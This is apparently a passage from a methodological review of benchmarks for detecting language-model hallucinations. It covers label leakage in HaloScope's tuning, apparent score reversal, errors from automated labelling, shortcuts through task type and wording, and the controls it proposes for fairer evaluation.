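Perplexity averaged 65% to 73% on the four models, and SAPLMA, the supervised multilayer probe, averaged 73% to 78%. HaloScope scored lower than both on every model.

However, the benchmark uses true labels to tune HaloScope, which is meant to work without them. Its version uses the labels of the training answers, which make up 60% of each data set, to choose the number of components, the direction of the score and one of 17 thresholds. It then trains its final classifier on the guessed labels, which is odd because anyone with that many true labels could train on them directly, as SAPLMA does.

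This version scored low even though labels helped it use the best number of components and the right direction. Distance from the centre was therefore a weak guide to errors in the token-averaged, final-layer activations it uses. The original method has not been tested on these tasks without labels.

HaloScope's scores for the two Llama models match to two decimal places on nine of the 17 data sets. Two different models would hardly ever produce that many matches, so this looks like a copying error.

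The per-data-set results include more than a thousand detector scores, and none is below 50%. Weak detectors on small test sets should fall below 50% quite often, so the benchmark probably reverses any score that does, turning 40% into 60%, for example. Knowing which scores to reverse requires the test labels, and reversing them makes useless detectors look slightly useful. HumanEval, one of the coding sets, leaves about 33 answers for testing. Reversing every score below 50% there would raise the average for a detector that guessed at random from 50% to about 59%.

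### Errors in the labels

Li and colleagues describe OpenHalDet's labels, which come from GPT-4o-mini, as a consistent standard for comparison rather than a human-certified judgement. Sharma and colleagues checked their labels against HARP's released labelling code and found agreement on more than 99% of 148,270 answers. But the two labelling rules are almost identical, so they would produce the same errors.

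The effect of errors depends on whether they are random. Let α be the share of answers labelled hallucinated that are really truthful, and β the share labelled truthful that are really hallucinated. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores among answers of the same true class, then

measured AUROC − 50% = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 50%)

With α and β both at 10%, a detector with a true AUROC of 90% would score 82%, and a perfect one would score only 90%. Random labelling errors make detectors look worse and shrink the gaps between them. A measured score above 90% would mean that the detector had also learned to predict the labelling errors.

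Systematic labelling errors can reverse a ranking of detectors. Suppose a data set has 40 short truthful answers, 20 long truthful answers and 40 long hallucinated ones, and the labelling rule marks every long answer as wrong because it differs too much from a short reference. A detector that measures only length matches every label and scores 100%. A detector that recognises truth perfectly scores 83%, because it gives a low risk to the 20 long truthful answers that are labelled wrong. With correct labels, the length detector would score 83% and the truth detector 100%.

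Rules based on word overlap make this kind of mistake, as the Hartford example showed. Du and colleagues' switch from BLEURT to ROUGE-L alone reversed the ranking of perplexity and lexical similarity. Having people check the labels on the data sets used for HaloScope, HARP and LOTUS would show how much of each score comes from agreeing with such mistakes.

### Shortcuts through task type

Detectors can exploit shortcuts even in human-labeled data such as RAGTruth. Its three tasks have very different error rates, so a detector could predict hallucinations partly from the type of task. For LLaMA-2-7B, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of texts written from structured data, 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries.

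Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a classifier that ignores the answer and predicts a hallucination whenever the task is to write from structured data. Its AUROC on the test set was 71.2%. SAPLMA scored 70.4%, and the two versions of ReDeEP, then the leading method on this data set, scored 73.3% and 74.6%. About 54% of the hallucinated answers and 12% of the truthful ones belong to that task, as calculated from the published test figures. Because the classifier gives only yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC is 50% plus half the difference between those shares, or about 71%.

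The first version of ReDeEP scored 64% on question answering, 58% on summaries and 40% on writing from data. All three scores are well below its overall 73%, for the same reason that ordinary AUROC exceeded within-question AUROC in the example with A and B. This shortcut is easy to use with activations because they can be used to identify the task. Prompts for writing from data contain JSON, a standard format for structured data, and a linear probe on the last token's activation identified this task perfectly.

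A detector's score of 73% can't be evidence of a hallucination signal when predicting from the task name alone scores 71%, though the detector may not be using that shortcut.

### Shortcuts through wording

A classifier can also use the words of an answer to predict its label. In the LOTUS experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression on each layer of Qwen, starting with the embedding output, where the activations do not yet relate the answer to the question. The classifier trained on the embedding output still scored 82.3% on TruthfulQA, compared with 87.9% at the best layer, and 77.3% on TyDiQA-GP, compared with 89.0%.

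This classifier used the 95th and 5th percentiles of each coordinate over the answer's tokens. These values depend on which tokens appear and how many there are, so they may reveal both vocabulary and length. Similar scores from later layers might be based on better evidence. But only the last 6 points on TruthfulQA and the last 12 on TyDiQA-GP clearly require the model to have processed the answer.

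Aiersilan's June 2026 study of models stored at reduced numerical precision has a similar problem. It supplies one true and one false answer for each prompt, and its linear probes score between 90% and 100%. The early peak in class separation on FEVER, described earlier, is one sign that the true and false examples differ in wording.

The attention results on HaluEval-QA, whose hallucinated answers come from GPT-style models, support the same conclusion. Aiersilan measured how widely the last token of the answer spreads its attention in the first block, and this measure alone had an AUROC of 87% to 94%. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer. But attention in the first block depends only on which tokens appear and where, so the measure can reflect word overlap, vocabulary or length, not whether the passage supports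 the claim.

Sampling methods had the opposite problem in this study. EigenScore got 43% to 53% because it measures how much the model's own answers to a prompt vary, while the labels apply to supplied answers that the model didn't write. Every prompt has one true and one false answer, so a score that depends only on the prompt can't separate them. Aiersilan therefore blames the test design rather than the methods. The probe scores also benefit from using the test results to pick the best layer for each model and data set.

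### Controls for a convincing test

A convincing test would use several of the model's own answers to each question and keep them all in either the training set or the test set. Questions that share a passage should stay together too. Researchers should choose the layer and every other setting without looking at the test answers. Dubanowska and colleagues go further and recommend tuning on one data set and testing on another, even for methods that don't train on labels.

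The detector then needs to beat several deliberately limited baselines. A probe on the activation at the end of the question, before the model answers, measures how much can be predicted from the question alone. Answer length and a classifier on the embedding output measure how much can be predicted from the wording. If the data mix several tasks, the baselines should include a rule that uses only the task. For a supervised subspace method, the most important baseline is a penalised linear probe on the whole activation, trained with the same labels.

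People should also check a random sample of the labels, with enough answers of each class to estimate α and β separately. If labeling errors are more common among long or unusually formatted answers, the researchers should rescore the detectors using only the human labels.

Results should include both ordinary and within-question AUROC, separately for each task, with the direction of the score fixed in advance. Answers to the same question are not independent, so confidence intervals should come from resampling questions rather than answers. This matters most when one class is rare. With Qwen on NQ Open, the test set had only about 280 correct answers, and LOTUS's score had a standard deviation of five points across splits, so its 0.2-point lead over ACT-ViT is meaningless.

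The original HaloScope paper does not include a run with every setting fixed in advance or a probe trained only on the 100 validation answers. These two experiments would be most informative if they used current models and the same test answers.
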